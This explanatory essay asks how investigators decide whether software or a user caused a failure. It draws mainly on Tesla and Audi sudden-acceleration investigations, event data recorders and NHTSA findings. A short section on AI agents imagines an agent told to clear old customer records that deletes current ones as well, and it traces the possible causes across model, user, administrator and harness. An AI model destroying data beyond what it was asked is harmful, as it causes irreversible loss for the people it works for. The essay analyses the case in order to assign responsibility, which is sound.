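# Deciding whether software or the user caused an AI failure

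## What does it mean to say that the software or the user caused a failure?

When a machine does harm while somebody is operating it, the operator tends to blame a malfunction and the maker tends to blame misuse. For decades, for example, drivers have reported cars that sped up strongly when they had not asked for it. Regulators call this sudden unintended acceleration, a name that leaves the cause open. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, investigates these reports. It has mostly concluded that the driver pressed the accelerator while meaning to press the brake, a mistake that engineers call pedal misapplication. It last reached this conclusion in December 2026, when it turned down a petition for a recall, according to Claims Journal's *Recall of 2.2 Million Tesla Vehicles Over Acceleration Claims Rejected* (2026).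 Users and makers of AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task by taking actions through software tools, now have the same argument but far less experience of how to settle it.

### One crash, two accounts

On the evening of May 6, 2019, a driver in Atlanta turned her 2018 Tesla Model 3 into her driveway, and the car hit the pillar between her two garage doors. By her account, she had stopped and was waiting for the garage door to open when the car took off. In a statement that NHTSA (2020) placed in its public file, she wrote that she knew what had happened and that she had not pressed the wrong pedal. In a letter to her in the same file, Tesla concluded from the car's diagnostic log, which stores data as the car runs, that she had pressed the accelerator and that the car had worked without fault. According to the letter, the accelerator reading rose from roughly 0 to as high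 as 88 percent in about a second, while the car was moving at about 5 miles per hour with the steering wheel turned sharply to the right.

Some drivers insist that their foot was on the brake the whole time. Ronald Belt, a retired physicist who argues for an electronic cause, reprints one such complaint from 2013 in *Sudden Unintended Acceleration in an All-Electric Vehicle* (2015). The owner of a Model S reports that the brake was "constantly applied" on the way down a driveway in San Diego, but a Tesla engineer told him that the accelerator had gone from 18 to 100 percent in a split second.

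A third party, NHTSA, checked the two accounts of the 2019 crash and sided with Tesla. Its *ODI Resume* (2021), which gives the agency's reasons for denying an earlier recall petition, compares the log with the driver's statements, a video from the car's front camera, and the event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of speed and pedal data around a crash. In the video, the car never stops and the garage doors stay closed. In the log, the accelerator returns to zero about 0.9 seconds before impact and the brake comes on half a second later, too late to prevent the crash.

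*Analysis of EDR Data*, an outside reading of the same recorder file, supported the driver's account on the assumption that the steering data had the wrong sign. Reversing the sign would make the data show the car veering left, as she remembered. The video rules this out because it shows the car turning right until it hits the pillar. The suspicion had some basis, though, since NHTSA found that another channel in the recorder report, forward acceleration, did have its sign reversed.

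### Cause, blame and liability

People who agreed on exactly what happened in that driveway could still disagree about what caused it, because "the cause" can mean several things. The most useful starting point is the but-for cause, which is something without which the harm would not have happened. In a model jury instruction, the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, explains the test as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. Its example is a collision in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. Each failure is a but-for cause, and neither has to be the sole or main cause.

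In a variant of the driveway crash, the motor controller gives the car a small push that nobody asked for. The push startles the driver, who stamps for the brake, and because the two pedals are close together, her foot lands on the accelerator. She would not have stamped without the push, and she would have stopped the car if her aim had been better or the pedals had been further apart. The software fault, the slip of the foot and the poor pedal layout are therefore all but-for causes of the crash, so "the software did it" and "the driver did it" are both true.

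NHTSA found no such push in the real log, and no sign that the design made a slip more likely. But government engineers in the 1980s suspected this kind of chain in the Audi 5000, according to the National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration*. They thought a faulty device for steadying the engine's idle speed may have startled some drivers, who then pressed the wrong pedal in a car whose layout they did not yet know.

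Even on the agency's own findings, software played a small part in the 2019 crash. Teslas had a program meant to recognise a probable wrong-pedal press and cut the motor. Its original version worked for cars moving straight towards an obstacle, but this driver was turning. If a version that handled turns would have cut the power in time, which is uncertain because the whole event took about two seconds, then the lack of one is also a but-for cause. Most people would hesitate to call a missing rescue feature the cause of the crash, though. The but-for test's main weakness is that it counts too many things as causes, including the pillar and the decision to buy the car. People choose from these causes the one that suits their purpose, and much of the quarrel between users and makers is about that choice.

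The test can also miss causes. If a fault had commanded full power in the same second that the driver floored the accelerator, either one alone would have been enough to cause the crash, so neither would count as a cause under the test. Courts have other rules for that situation.

Blame is a separate question from cause. To blame someone is to hold that they should have acted otherwise, and a person whose foot slips can cause great harm but deserve little blame. Legal liability, which determines who must pay or be punished, is separate from both. Under some product laws, a maker can owe damages without having been careless.

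A crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 shows how all of these differ. A Tesla left the road at over 70 miles per hour and killed a 76-year-old woman in her home. The driver said that the car was in self-driving mode. ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026) reports that federal crash investigators confirmed he had engaged the system, but said he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter, which in Texas depends on whether he was reckless. The woman's family sued Tesla. The National Transportation Safety Board, which has no power to punish, is looking for the probable cause so that it can recommend ways to prevent similar crashes. NHTSA is also investigating. The pedal reading is relevant to all of these cases and investigations but doesn't settle any of them by itself, partly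 because it doesn't show whether he meant to press that pedal.

### Could it happen, and did it happen here?

Lawyers distinguish general causation, whether a fault can produce this kind of failure, from specific causation, whether it produced this particular failure. People arguing about software often treat evidence of the first as proof of the second.

Toyota's cars are the standard example. In 2010 NHTSA asked NASA to examine their electronic throttles. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) reports that two faults could in theory combine, under very specific conditions, to cause unintended acceleration. NASA found no evidence that this had ever happened on the road. Its findings therefore give limited support for general causation and none for specific causation in any known crash.

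The same two steps apply to Belt's 2015 paper. Belt proposes that if a Tesla's supply voltage dips at the instant the controller samples it, the controller makes a wrong correction, and the error grows with every pass through the control loop until the motor is at full torque. He acknowledges that nobody had yet tested the theory. Even if the theory is right, a runaway of that kind would happen with the driver's foot off the accelerator, so the log ought to show high torque and a pedal reading near zero. In the 2019 crash, the pedal reading was 88 percent. The 2015 mechanism therefore did not drive that car into the pillar, and anyone who still suspects the electronics has to explain how the pedal reading could be false.

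### The possible verdicts

An investigation of this sort can end in five ways.

- Software defect: the program, or the electronics it runs on, produced a dangerous action that the user's input did not call for.
- User error: the product responded as its makers intended to an input that the user gave by mistake.
- Design-induced error: the user made the mistake, and the product's design made that mistake likely. A petitioner argued this about Tesla's controls, and NHTSA denied the petition in March 2026.
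- A mixture, as in the imagined version of the driveway crash.
- Undetermined: the evidence does not favour any of the others strongly enough.

Investigators and newspapers tend to neglect the verdict "undetermined". For the petition it closed in 2021, NHTSA reviewed 217 crashes. It had recorded data or video for 118 of them, no data were available for 80, and it did not obtain any for the other 19. In its summary, NHTSA found pedal misapplication in every case *where event data was available*, but in its conclusion it attributed the crashes in the complaints to pedal misapplication generally. That may well be right, since most of the crashes without data also happened in parking lots and driveways, like those with data. But it is still an inference from that resemblance, so the verdict for any one of those 99 crashes should be "undetermined, probably pedal misapplication".

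### Different questions, different answers

A regulator, a jury and an engineer can look at the same crash and reach different answers without any of them being wrong.

According to the National Academies, NHTSA can establish a safety defect only by proving that substantial numbers of failures have occurred or are likely to occur across a fleet, and that they pose an unreasonable risk. Its inquiries do not try to explore every conceivable way the electronics could fail. When deciding on a petition, the agency may also weigh its own resources and its chances in court. A denial therefore means that the agency did not expect an investigation to end in a recall order, and in the 2021 denial it expressly left open a different finding on new evidence. Similarly, the December 2026 finding of likely driver error covers only the reports that the agency reviewed, as Lee-Jones (2026) points out in *NHTSA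 Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition*.

A jury in a civil case considers one event and decides whether the claim is more likely than not to be true, meaning a probability above 50 percent. In a criminal case, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. An engineer doesn't need to meet either standard, because even a one-in-twenty chance that a part caused the failure is reason enough to change it if the change is inexpensive and the harm is serious.

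Suppose that in a fleet of a million cars, drivers blame the car for 200 crashes. In 198 of them the driver hit the wrong pedal, and in the other two a rare electronic fault opened the throttle and left no trace. The regulator sees at most two failures in a million cars and orders no recall. A jury that knows only these totals should put the chance of a fault in any given crash at 1 percent and find for the maker, which will be wrong in two of the 200 cases. If one of those two drivers has a video of her foot on the brake, the jury should find for her, but the regulator's decision still stands. The engineer adds a brake override, which cuts engine or motor power when the driver presses both pedals together. It might have saved those two drivers, but it would not help someone whose foot never reached the brake. NASA observed in its study of Toyota's cars that an override defends against unwanted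 engine power from a wide range of causes, so an engineer can add one without first determining which cause was responsible.

### Kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence come up repeatedly. Testimony is the only direct evidence of what the user meant to do, but it relies on memory of an event that may have lasted two seconds. Recorded data show the order and timing of inputs and responses, if the sensors and the recorder were working. Physical traces, such as a frayed throttle cable or a floor mat jammed against a pedal, can prove a mechanical fault, but a software fault may leave none. Experts can search source code for errors that could produce the failure, which is mainly evidence of general causation. Reproducing the failure on purpose proves that it is possible. Statistics over many cases can reveal a pattern that no single crash would. For example, NHTSA found that the accelerator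 had reached 85 percent or more in 97 percent of the Tesla crashes with log data, and about half of all the crashes happened within the driver's first six months with the car.

Evidence helps decide between two explanations only to the extent that it would look different if the rival explanation were true. Belt argues that his electronic theory is better because it fits the testimony of the many drivers who say they never touched the accelerator, whereas the wrong-pedal theory requires them to be mistaken. But a driver who presses the accelerator believing it is the brake will afterwards sincerely say that she was braking. Both theories predict the same testimony, so it does little to help us choose between them.

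### From the pedal to the wheels

In older cars, a cable ran from the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. With electronic throttle control, sensors measure the pedal's position, a computer reads their signals, and a small electric motor opens the valve. A battery-electric car has no throttle, so the computer turns the pedal signal directly into a command for motor torque.

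Tesla's version, as NHTSA describes it, has two independent sensors on the pedal. The voltage from one rises half as steeply as the voltage from the other, so a short circuit that forced both to the same value would be detectable because it would break the fixed ratio. The main processor sets the torque. A second processor checks both signals and independently calculates what the torque should be, and a mismatch cuts the torque to zero. The drive unit also sends the digitised pedal signal to the car's internal network, where both the log and the event data recorder get their copies. Those records therefore show the signal that the computer received. They don't directly show that a foot pressed the pedal, though that is usually a safe inference.

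Pressing the brake pedal pushes fluid through hydraulic lines to the wheels, and in the Teslas that NHTSA examined, this system was completely independent of the motor control. For a car to surge while the driver is braking, it would have to produce power that nobody requested and its brakes would have to fail at the same moment. NHTSA knew of no single fault that could cause both. Its Toyota work adds one qualification for petrol cars, where engine vacuum provides the power assistance for the brakes. A driver who pumps the pedal repeatedly while the throttle is stuck open can use up that assistance, after which the brakes may no longer stop the car.

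### The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent has more parts than a pedal circuit, and often more than one maker. Its central part is the model, which takes in text and produces text but cannot by itself delete a file or send a payment. A second program, the harness, gives the model its standing instructions, the user's request and a list of tools, such as a command line or a connection to a web service. When the model produces a request to use a tool, the harness checks it against the permissions somebody has set, then runs the tool, refuses, or asks the user for approval. The harness returns the result to the model as text, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. The trace is the time-ordered record of these steps, and is the agent's nearest equivalent to a vehicle log.

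Suppose a user types "clear out the old customer records" and the agent deletes current ones as well. The model may have misread a date field, or the user may not have said what counted as old. An administrator may have given the agent permission to delete anything, or the harness may have shown an approval box that named the command but not the number of records. Each of these could be a but-for cause, and four different parties might be responsible for them.

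Sorting AI failures is harder than sorting car failures for two reasons. First, a typed instruction leaves gaps that the model has to fill, so the user and the maker may disagree about what the input was before they get to what went wrong. A driver's input on the accelerator is a single number between 0 and 100 percent, and we can say exactly what the car should do with it. Second, many restrictions on agents are only sentences in the standing instructions, such as "do not delete anything without asking", so they depend on the same model whose mistakes they are supposed to stop. A permission check that runs outside the model works somewhat like the car's hydraulic brake line, because nothing in the model's text can switch it off.

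## How did investigators of the 1980s decide that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal?

In the 1980s the Audi 5000, a German luxury car, drew far more complaints of sudden acceleration than any other car on American roads. By October 1988 its drivers had blamed sudden acceleration for 556 crashes per 100,000 cars sold, compared with 28 for the next-worst model. Both figures come from a government study of the Audi, reprinted as an appendix to *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration* (Pollard and Sussman, 1989). The National Academies' *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* repeats them but mistakenly gives 28 as the average for all cars, which makes the Audi look less unusual than it was.

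The complaints were similar. The driver started the car and shifted out of park, the car shot forwards or backwards, and the brakes seemed to do nothing. Cars went forwards about as often as backwards. Many were nearly new, and inspectors usually found no fault in them.

Volkswagen of America, which imported the car, said these drivers had pressed the accelerator by mistake. In 1982 it also altered the accelerator pedal so floor mats would not interfere with it, and in 1983 it added a plate that raised the brake pedal. In 1986 it began installing a shift interlock, which keeps the transmission in park until the driver presses the brake.

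On November 23, 1986, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* showed an Audi's accelerator going to the floor by itself. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition, DP99-004* (2000), which reviews this history while rejecting a later petition, explains that a plaintiff's consultant had drilled a hole in the transmission and was injecting compressed air to move the throttle linkage, with the switch out of the camera's view.

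The stunt had some basis in engineering, because in Audis built before 1984 a rigid linkage joined the transmission to the throttle. Government engineers also opened the throttle through this linkage by forcing up the fluid pressure. They calculated that this would take at least 117 pounds per square inch at a valve where the pressure normally never exceeds 85, and they found no plausible way for that to happen without leaving evidence. The complaint rate was stronger evidence against the linkage as the cause. From 1984 Audi used a linkage that could not move the throttle, and the rate did not drop.

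Complaints about the Audi peaked while network television was discussing the car. Publicity can prompt drivers to report genuine faults, but it can also persuade drivers who pressed the wrong pedal that the car was to blame. The peak is therefore weak evidence about the cause, and the figure of 556 partly measures how much attention the car was getting.

### The argument of the Silver Book

In October 1987, the head of NHTSA ordered a wider review from the Transportation Systems Center, a research centre in the same government department. John Pollard and Donald Sussman wrote the report, which became known as the Silver Book, and eight outside specialists reviewed the material. The report concentrates on ten vehicle models and on high-power accelerations from a standstill or very low speed, with an apparent loss of braking.

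A petrol engine makes much more power only if it takes in more air and more fuel together. Extra fuel alone floods it, and extra air alone weakens the mixture. No error in a computer that controlled only the fuel could therefore make the car accelerate at full power. Something also had to open the throttle to let in more air, and in these cars only the driver's foot or the cruise control could plausibly do that. A frayed cable, a broken spring or a floor mat could hold the throttle open after the driver had pressed the pedal. The investigators confirmed a number of such cases, but a mechanic can usually find a frayed cable when inspecting the car.

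The cruise control was therefore the main suspect. Engineers ran Audi's units for months in a test chamber, varying the temperature and supply voltage, and operated a CB radio transmitter beside the units. Another team fired 25,000-volt sparks at the controls of whole cars. The resulting disturbances either closed the throttle or were too brief to open it noticeably. Tests like these might miss a rare fault, but other evidence also suggested that the cruise control was not the cause. The Audi's unit received no power when the car was in reverse, as it was in half of the incidents. Complaint rates were also about the same for cars with and without cruise control. That comparison is valid even if nobody knows how the unit might fail.

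Investigators also tested the brakes. When test drivers held the brake firmly and opened the throttle wide, the cars did not move. In a harder test, the drivers accelerated at full throttle for two seconds, then put 60 pounds of force on the brake while the throttle stayed open. The two Audis stopped in 15 and 17 feet, about the same as with the throttle closed, but a Chevrolet Camaro needed 82 feet instead of 22. Powerful rear-wheel-drive cars did worst in reverse, where the shortest stop took 175 to 200 pounds of force, more than about half of women can exert. A weaker driver braking a Camaro could therefore fail to stop it if the throttle stuck open, but this could not easily happen in an Audi, the car with the most complaints.

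That left the possibility that the brakes had failed too. Brakes fail completely when they lose hydraulic fluid, and the leak would still be there afterwards. The Audi's power assistance could fade and then recover, but with the engine idling, the driver would have had to press the pedal about 18 times in 18 seconds to exhaust it. With the engine racing, the pump would have restored the assistance as fast as the driver used it. Only a handful of the thousands of cars in the complaints showed the damage that a brake failure leaves.

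A mechanical fault could therefore explain the typical complaint only if the throttle and brakes had failed together and both faults had disappeared before anyone inspected the car. Pollard and Sussman found no mechanism that would do this. Where there was no sign of a sticking throttle or a cruise-control fault, they called it an "inescapable conclusion" that the driver had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake or along with it.

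### How far elimination can go

This is inference by elimination, in which investigators list the possible causes, rule out all but one, and accept the one that is left. It goes wrong if they rule out the true cause by mistake or never list it.

Suppose an investigator starts by giving a wrong pedal a 60 percent chance, the faults on the list 38 percent, and causes nobody has thought of 2 percent. Ruling out the listed faults leaves 60 against 2, so the wrong pedal is now about 97 percent likely. If the investigator had instead given 20 percent to the listed faults and 20 percent to causes nobody has thought of, the same tests would leave 60 against 20, or 75 percent. The difference comes entirely from how well the investigator understands the machine.

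Engineers had good reason to think that they understood the cars of the 1980s. They ruled out causes most convincingly by relying on physical limits, which did not require a list of every possible fault. For instance, a car's idle control valve could let through only a limited amount of air, however badly the control failed. This reasoning does not apply to electronic throttle control, because a computer opens the throttle. According to the National Academies, NHTSA stopped citing the Silver Book's test results for later models as designs changed during the 1990s.

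A weaker premise was that an intermittent electronic fault should be reproducible in the car or on a bench, even if it left no physical trace. The Audi study itself describes a controller that malfunctioned five times in two weeks, but not once in six weeks after its circuit board was thoroughly cleaned. An engineer who tested only the cleaned unit would have found no fault.

Besides ruling out other causes, investigators had evidence that pointed to the drivers. Almost none of the complaints concerned cars with manual transmissions, even though these share most of their engine parts with the automatics. A driver has to place both feet correctly to get a manual car moving, so a slip is much less likely. The comparison is a little weaker than it looks, because a clutch would also help a driver escape a genuine surge.

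### The part that did fail

From 1984 the Audi 5000 had an electronic idle stabiliser, a valve that lets a little air past the closed throttle to keep the engine turning steadily. When its controller failed, probably from overheating in many cases, the valve could open fully and add about 20 horsepower. The car then lurched at up to 0.3 g, roughly as hard as a subway car brakes in an emergency. Most of the acceleration faded within two seconds, although the car could eventually reach 40 miles per hour if nobody braked. The fault was intermittent, and the Audi study concluded that neither the standard workshop test nor an inspection after a crash was likely to detect it.

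The brakes could easily hold the car against a surge of this size, but the lurch might still startle a driver into pressing the wrong pedal. Researchers tested this with cars in which an experimenter could trigger a surge without warning. NHTSA's test centre tested 32 drivers in a 1986 Audi, and one apparently hit the accelerator and lost control so badly that the experimenter cut the engine. John Tomerlin, working for the magazine *Road & Track*, saw two such errors among 130 drivers, and one more among 169 drivers in a car whose throttle he could open fully. In total, there were 4 errors among 331 drivers, or about 1.2 percent.

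If 100,000 Audis had each surged once, even an error rate of 1.2 percent would mean that drivers pressed the wrong pedal about 1,200 times, more than enough to account for 556 crashes. This is only a rough check, since four errors are too few to give a reliable rate and nobody knows how many cars surged. But it shows that a minor electronic fault could have set off many serious crashes, each of which would not have happened without both the valve's fault and the driver's mistake. The stabiliser cannot be the whole explanation, because drivers also complained about Audis built before 1984, which didn't have one.

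### Pressing the wrong pedal without knowing it

The driver-error finding is plausible only if an experienced driver can miss the brake, fail to notice, and keep pressing the accelerator for as long as 12 seconds. The psychologist Richard Schmidt explained how this could happen in *Unintended Acceleration* (1989).

In Schmidt's account, the driver decides to brake and starts the right movement, but her spinal cord and muscles do not produce exactly the same force and timing every time. The path of her foot therefore varies a little, and very occasionally her foot lands on the wrong pedal.

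The driver has no wrong decision to remember, because she made none. Braking is so practised that the movement itself gives her little useful feedback. When the car leaps forward, shock and lack of time put her in a state close to panic, in which people stop working through their options, such as switching off the ignition. She believes her foot is on the brake and the car is not stopping, so she presses harder, and the car goes faster. A single slip of the foot would therefore feel to her as if the engine had run away and the brakes had failed at the same instant, a coincidence that is extremely unlikely mechanically.

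Pollard and Sussman add that in the high-complaint cars they tested, one foot could press both pedals at once. This felt much like pressing the brake alone. They also suggest that a driver whose brain is overloaded may remember the movement they intended instead of the one their foot made.

All this shows that a sincere driver can be wrong, but not that any particular driver was. Schmidt went too far in later suggesting that perhaps every crash in the 2009 and 2010 wave of complaints was a pedal error. NHTSA's 2011 report on Toyota attributed the few long, high-speed runaways to floor mats that had trapped the accelerator.

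### Which drivers, and where

A faulty chip should fail about as often for a 25-year-old driver as for a 65-year-old, but pressing the wrong pedal may well be more common in some age groups. The Audi study compared the drivers in reported sudden accelerations with those in 704 Audi accidents of all kinds in Texas. People aged 50 and over made up 45 percent of the drivers in the sudden accelerations but 12 percent of those in the Texas accidents. For people under 30, the figures were 9 percent and 39 percent. A 1986 NHTSA analysis that adjusted for miles driven found that drivers over 60 had two to seven times their expected share of incidents.

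Age is an imperfect test because older people make more short trips for shopping and appointments. They start their cars more often per mile driven, so any fault that occurred on shifting into gear would also affect them more often per mile. But this is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

Women were the drivers in 57 percent of the Audi incidents, compared with 33 percent of all American accidents and 49 percent of Audi accidents in Texas. Most of the excess over the national figure therefore reflects who drove Audis.

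Later NHTSA research on pedal errors had the same problem. It again found that a high proportion of the drivers were women, and that these crashes happened most often in parking lots. The researchers suggested that women might spend more time in parking lots, or that cars might fit shorter drivers less well. Safety Research & Strategies (2012), a consulting firm critical of the agency, objected that the study gave mostly raw numbers rather than rates. The objection is fair, because a group that does most of the parking will have most of the parking crashes even if its members are no more likely than other drivers to miss the brake.

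### What the shift interlock changed

Installing shift interlocks was close to running an experiment, because an interlock changes what the driver's foot does without changing the engine. Between September 1986 and November 1988, Audis with an interlock drew about 60 percent fewer complaints than Audis without one. NHTSA later found similar drops in its own complaint files for three Ford lines.

| Model | Complaints per 100,000 cars, no interlock | Complaints per 100,000 cars, with interlock |
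|---|---|---|
| Ford Thunderbird and Mercury Cougar | 17.3 | 2.9 |
| Ford Aerostar | 16.6 | 1.7 |
| Lincoln Town Car | 14.8 | 4.1 |

These falls are hard to reconcile with a fault that opens the throttle and disables the brakes together, since pressing the brake to leave park would fix neither problem. They are easier to reconcile with a milder fault that makes the engine surge just as the driver shifts into gear. A foot already on the brake would hold the car, and the driver would notice only a puzzling noise when the car might otherwise have crashed. The interlock would protect against that surge as well as against pressing the wrong pedal.

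The comparisons also leave other explanations open. Audi owners who had received the interlock may have been slower to suspect their cars afterwards. The Town Car got the interlock and a completely new cruise control within ten days of each other in November 1991, so either could in principle have caused the fall for that model.

Some complaints continued, because an interlock does nothing once the car is in gear. It also gives no protection if it is disabled. In Minneapolis, a city garage inadvertently disabled the interlock in a police van, which later accelerated into a parade crowd and killed two people. By 2011, according to CNNMoney's *Hit the brakes! Drivers hit the gas instead* (2011), all new cars had interlocks and most brake pedals sat higher than the accelerator.

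### The critics

Samuel Sero, an electrical engineer who testified for people suing Ford, thought that the Silver Book had dismissed the cruise control as a cause too readily. He proposed that stray electrical connections could switch it on in a stationary car and then disappear, for example when moisture dried out. Under questioning in 1999, he agreed that he had never been able to verify this. NHTSA found a way to test the idea without detecting the fault itself. From 1988 to 1990, Ford built the Town Car with a circuit that could not supply enough power to work the cruise control's valves while the car stood still. If Sero was right, complaints about those cars should have been much rarer. Their complaint rate was instead 15.1 per 100,000, compared with 13.7 for the Town Cars with the circuit he suspected.

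Belt (2025), in *NHTSA's 1989 Pollard and Sussman Report Concluding Pedal Confusion is the Cause*, tries to explain the Audi complaints without pedal error. He argues that when the idle stabiliser is stuck open, the engine runs at a speed where its torque rises as it slows down. Braking slows the engine, which raises the torque, and the driver feels the brakes weaken. The effect may well exist, but the 1989 brake tests limit how strong it could be. The Audis in those tests stopped within 17 feet even with the throttle wide open, which gives the engine far more air than the stabiliser can. Belt also claims that his mechanism proves the drivers were braking, since only braking would have slowed the engine, but this assumes the point in dispute.

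Other critics object more to how carmakers and regulators used the finding than to the finding itself. Safety Research & Strategies' *Sudden Unintended Acceleration* counts poor pedal placement and the lack of an interlock as design defects that induce driver error. Pollard and Sussman would mostly have agreed, since they identified wider pedal spacing, a higher brake pedal and interlocks as ways to reduce the problem. But "the driver pressed the wrong pedal" is easier to remember, and costs the carmaker less, than the reasons why drivers of some cars did so more often.

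Belt's complaint that NHTSA kept relying on the 1989 conclusion is better supported. The National Academies confirm that NHTSA's investigators kept using the Silver Book's description of a typical pedal error to sort new complaints long after the cars had changed. This saves effort, but if a new electronic fault produced complaints that matched the old description, the agency would blame the driver and might never look for the fault.

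By 2010, investigators could check the rule independently using vehicles' event data recorders. That year, NHTSA inspected vehicles after alleged unintended accelerations and read their recorders. It reported that, apart from one case of a trapped pedal, the drivers had been pressing the accelerator and had braked either not at all or only in the last second or so.

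## What can recorded data settle, and when is the recorder in doubt?

Event data recorders (EDRs) give investigators measurements of the pedals during a crash, which investigators in the 1980s lacked. A Tesla keeps two such records, a short one in the EDR and a longer one in the vehicle log. The numbers in both pass through several electronic components, and an error in any component can end up in the record.

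### How a pedal press becomes a record

According to NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021), converters in a Tesla's drive unit turn the voltages from the pedal sensors into numbers, updated every 10 milliseconds. The drive unit sends these readings over the car's internal network. The log stores a timestamped copy at fixed intervals. The airbag controller, which contains the EDR, holds another copy in temporary memory and saves it permanently only when it detects an impact.

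The two records have different strengths, as NHTSA's figures for the Model 3's speed data show.

| | EDR | Vehicle log |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per second | 5 | 1 |
| Smallest difference in speed | 1 mph | 0.05 mph |
| Longest delay | about 200 milliseconds | about 10 milliseconds |

A car moving at 15 miles per hour covers more than four feet in 200 milliseconds, so the last speed in the EDR may have been measured several feet before the wall. The log has less delay and is more exact, but it can miss changes between samples a second apart. If the pedal reading is 0 in one sample and 88 percent in the next, those samples can't show whether the reading climbed steadily or jumped.

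US federal rules require less than this. Carmakers do not have to fit an EDR, but if a car has one, it must store the speed, the accelerator or throttle position, and whether the brake was on, twice a second for the five seconds before a crash. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule that raises this to ten samples a second over 20 seconds, with a compliance date of September 2027. The longer window should help most with long runaways, where a five-second record may begin after the car has already started to surge. The brake field still records only "on" or "off", so it does not distinguish a light touch from a hard stamp.

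### What NHTSA found in 2021

The largest published set of such records for Teslas comes from the petition that NHTSA denied in January 2021. Fox Business' *NHTSA clears Tesla of unintended acceleration claims* reports that the petitioner, an investor named Brian Sparks, held a short position in Tesla's stock. He stood to gain if the share price fell, and Tesla had the opposite interest. Neither interest is evidence of what the pedals did, but both are reasons to prefer evidence that the interested party could not have shaped.

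Of the 217 crashes it reviewed, NHTSA set aside six as unrelated to sudden acceleration. The other 211 all happened where a driver would normally be braking, 86 percent of them in parking lots, driveways and similar places. Almost all ended within three seconds.

In the 118 crashes with recorded data or video, the evidence included pedal timing as well as very high accelerator readings. In 97 percent of cases, the press that produced the highest reading began within two seconds of the collision. Drivers did not brake in 90 percent of the crashes, and in the other 10 percent they braked less than a second before impact. In the few cases where a driver pressed both pedals together, the brake override cut the motor's torque.

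NHTSA also found no case in which the motor produced torque without a matching accelerator reading. A bug in the torque calculation, or a fault in the electronics that drive the motor, would make the car surge while the pedal reading stayed near zero. The records are therefore strong evidence against any fault that comes after the pedal reading, but much weaker evidence against a fault that corrupts the reading itself.

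Repair histories supported the same conclusion. Among 204 of the cars in the complaints, NHTSA found only two with a diagnosed fault in the pedal, motor or brake systems. In one, a drive unit fault cut the torque to zero, and the driver felt a jerk and then a loss of power. In the other, the driver's foot apparently damaged a pedal sensor during the crash, after the pedal reading had reached 88.4 percent. The computer cut the torque within 0.04 seconds of detecting the damage.

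NHTSA excluded six crashes, so the claim that pedal error explained every case with data depends partly on what counts as a case. In one of the six, a car had stopped behind another at a red light with its adaptive cruise control on, and then moved unexpectedly. NHTSA had reason to separate this from complaints about a faulty pedal or motor. But a driver would naturally describe it as a car that moved by itself, and the finding about pedal error does not cover it.

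In another excluded case, the evidence cleared the driver. The owner of a 2015 Model S in Lancaster, California, parked it on a sloping driveway and got out, and the car moved down to the street. This happened three times in half an hour, and once the car hit a parked vehicle. The owner believed the front wheels were under power, but according to the log, the car was off and neither motor was producing torque. The driveway had fresh snow on it, and NHTSA concluded that the car had most likely slid.

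### The driveway crash, second by second

NHTSA reconstructed the last seven seconds of the Atlanta driveway crash of May 2019 from the log. All the times are approximate.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 | The car finishes a right turn and the steering returns to centre |
| 7 to 6 | The driver releases the accelerator, and the motor starts to slow the car |
| 5 | The car begins turning right towards the driveway |
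| 2 | The accelerator reading starts to rise from zero |
| 1 | The reading reaches 88 percent |
| 0.9 | The reading is back at zero |
| 0.4 | The driver presses the brake |
| 0.2 | The anti-lock brakes start working |
| 0 | The car hits the pillar |

The most telling evidence is at the end of this sequence, where the accelerator reading dropped to zero almost as soon as it peaked, and the brake came on half a second later. One would expect this if the driver had pressed the wrong pedal and then moved to the right one. An electronic fault could also have cleared at that moment, but only by coincidence.

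The driver's correction came too late. NHTSA estimates that the car was within about five feet of the wall when the anti-lock brakes activated. Covering five feet in 0.2 seconds implies a speed of about 17 miles per hour, and stopping from that speed takes roughly 12 feet, even with hard braking on a dry road.

She may well have been sincere when she said she had not pressed the wrong pedal, because her foot did end up on the brake. But according to the log, she was pressing the wrong pedal during the second and a half before that.

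### Two errors in the recorder

The EDR report from the same crash wrongly showed the car slowing down when it was speeding up, and left out the late brake press.

Acceleration is the rate at which speed changes, so the recorded values for the two must agree. A car that goes from 5 to 10 miles per hour in one second has an average forward acceleration of about 0.23 g. The Model 3 reports gave such figures a minus sign. The sign was wrong, because the motor's speed and the accelerator reading rose with the car's speed, and the video showed a brief surge forward. Tesla confirmed that older versions of its reporting service had reversed the sign, and said that a later version corrected it. The mistake therefore appears to have been in the software that turns a recorder file into a readable report, and rereading the same file with the newer version should remove it.

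In a June 2020 paper, Ronald Belt treated the reversed figures as correct. They appeared to show the car slowing as the accelerator reading rose, then surging when the driver braked. Belt concluded that a faulty brake-light switch had made the brake pedal act like an accelerator, and suggested that this caused more than 70 percent of sudden accelerations in Teslas. The EDR showed no brake press, which would have made a faulty switch seem more plausible.

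To maintain that one field was wrong, Belt had to explain away several accurate ones. He had to find another reason for the rise in the accelerator reading, and his account also required a swerve to the left that the video does not show and a large power command from the stability control system. NHTSA replied that stability control in these cars cannot command forward power, and that the log showed the brake switch working.

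Nobody has explained why the brake press is missing from the EDR data. The driver braked about 0.4 seconds before impact, which should have left time for at least one EDR sample. The log also shows the airbag controller had received the brake signal. Tesla said it could not investigate further without an original copy of the EDR report, and the petitioner had supplied only an incomplete one.

NHTSA noted that this was the only crash in its review where the log had the brake on at impact and the EDR did not. But there were few chances for such a mismatch, because late braking occurred in only 10 percent of the crashes, or at most about a dozen. The EDR therefore failed to record at least one late brake press in about twelve. This makes an EDR entry of "brake off" weak evidence about the last half second. It is much stronger evidence against a driver's claim that she was braking throughout,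 because the EDR would have had to miss the brake in many consecutive samples.

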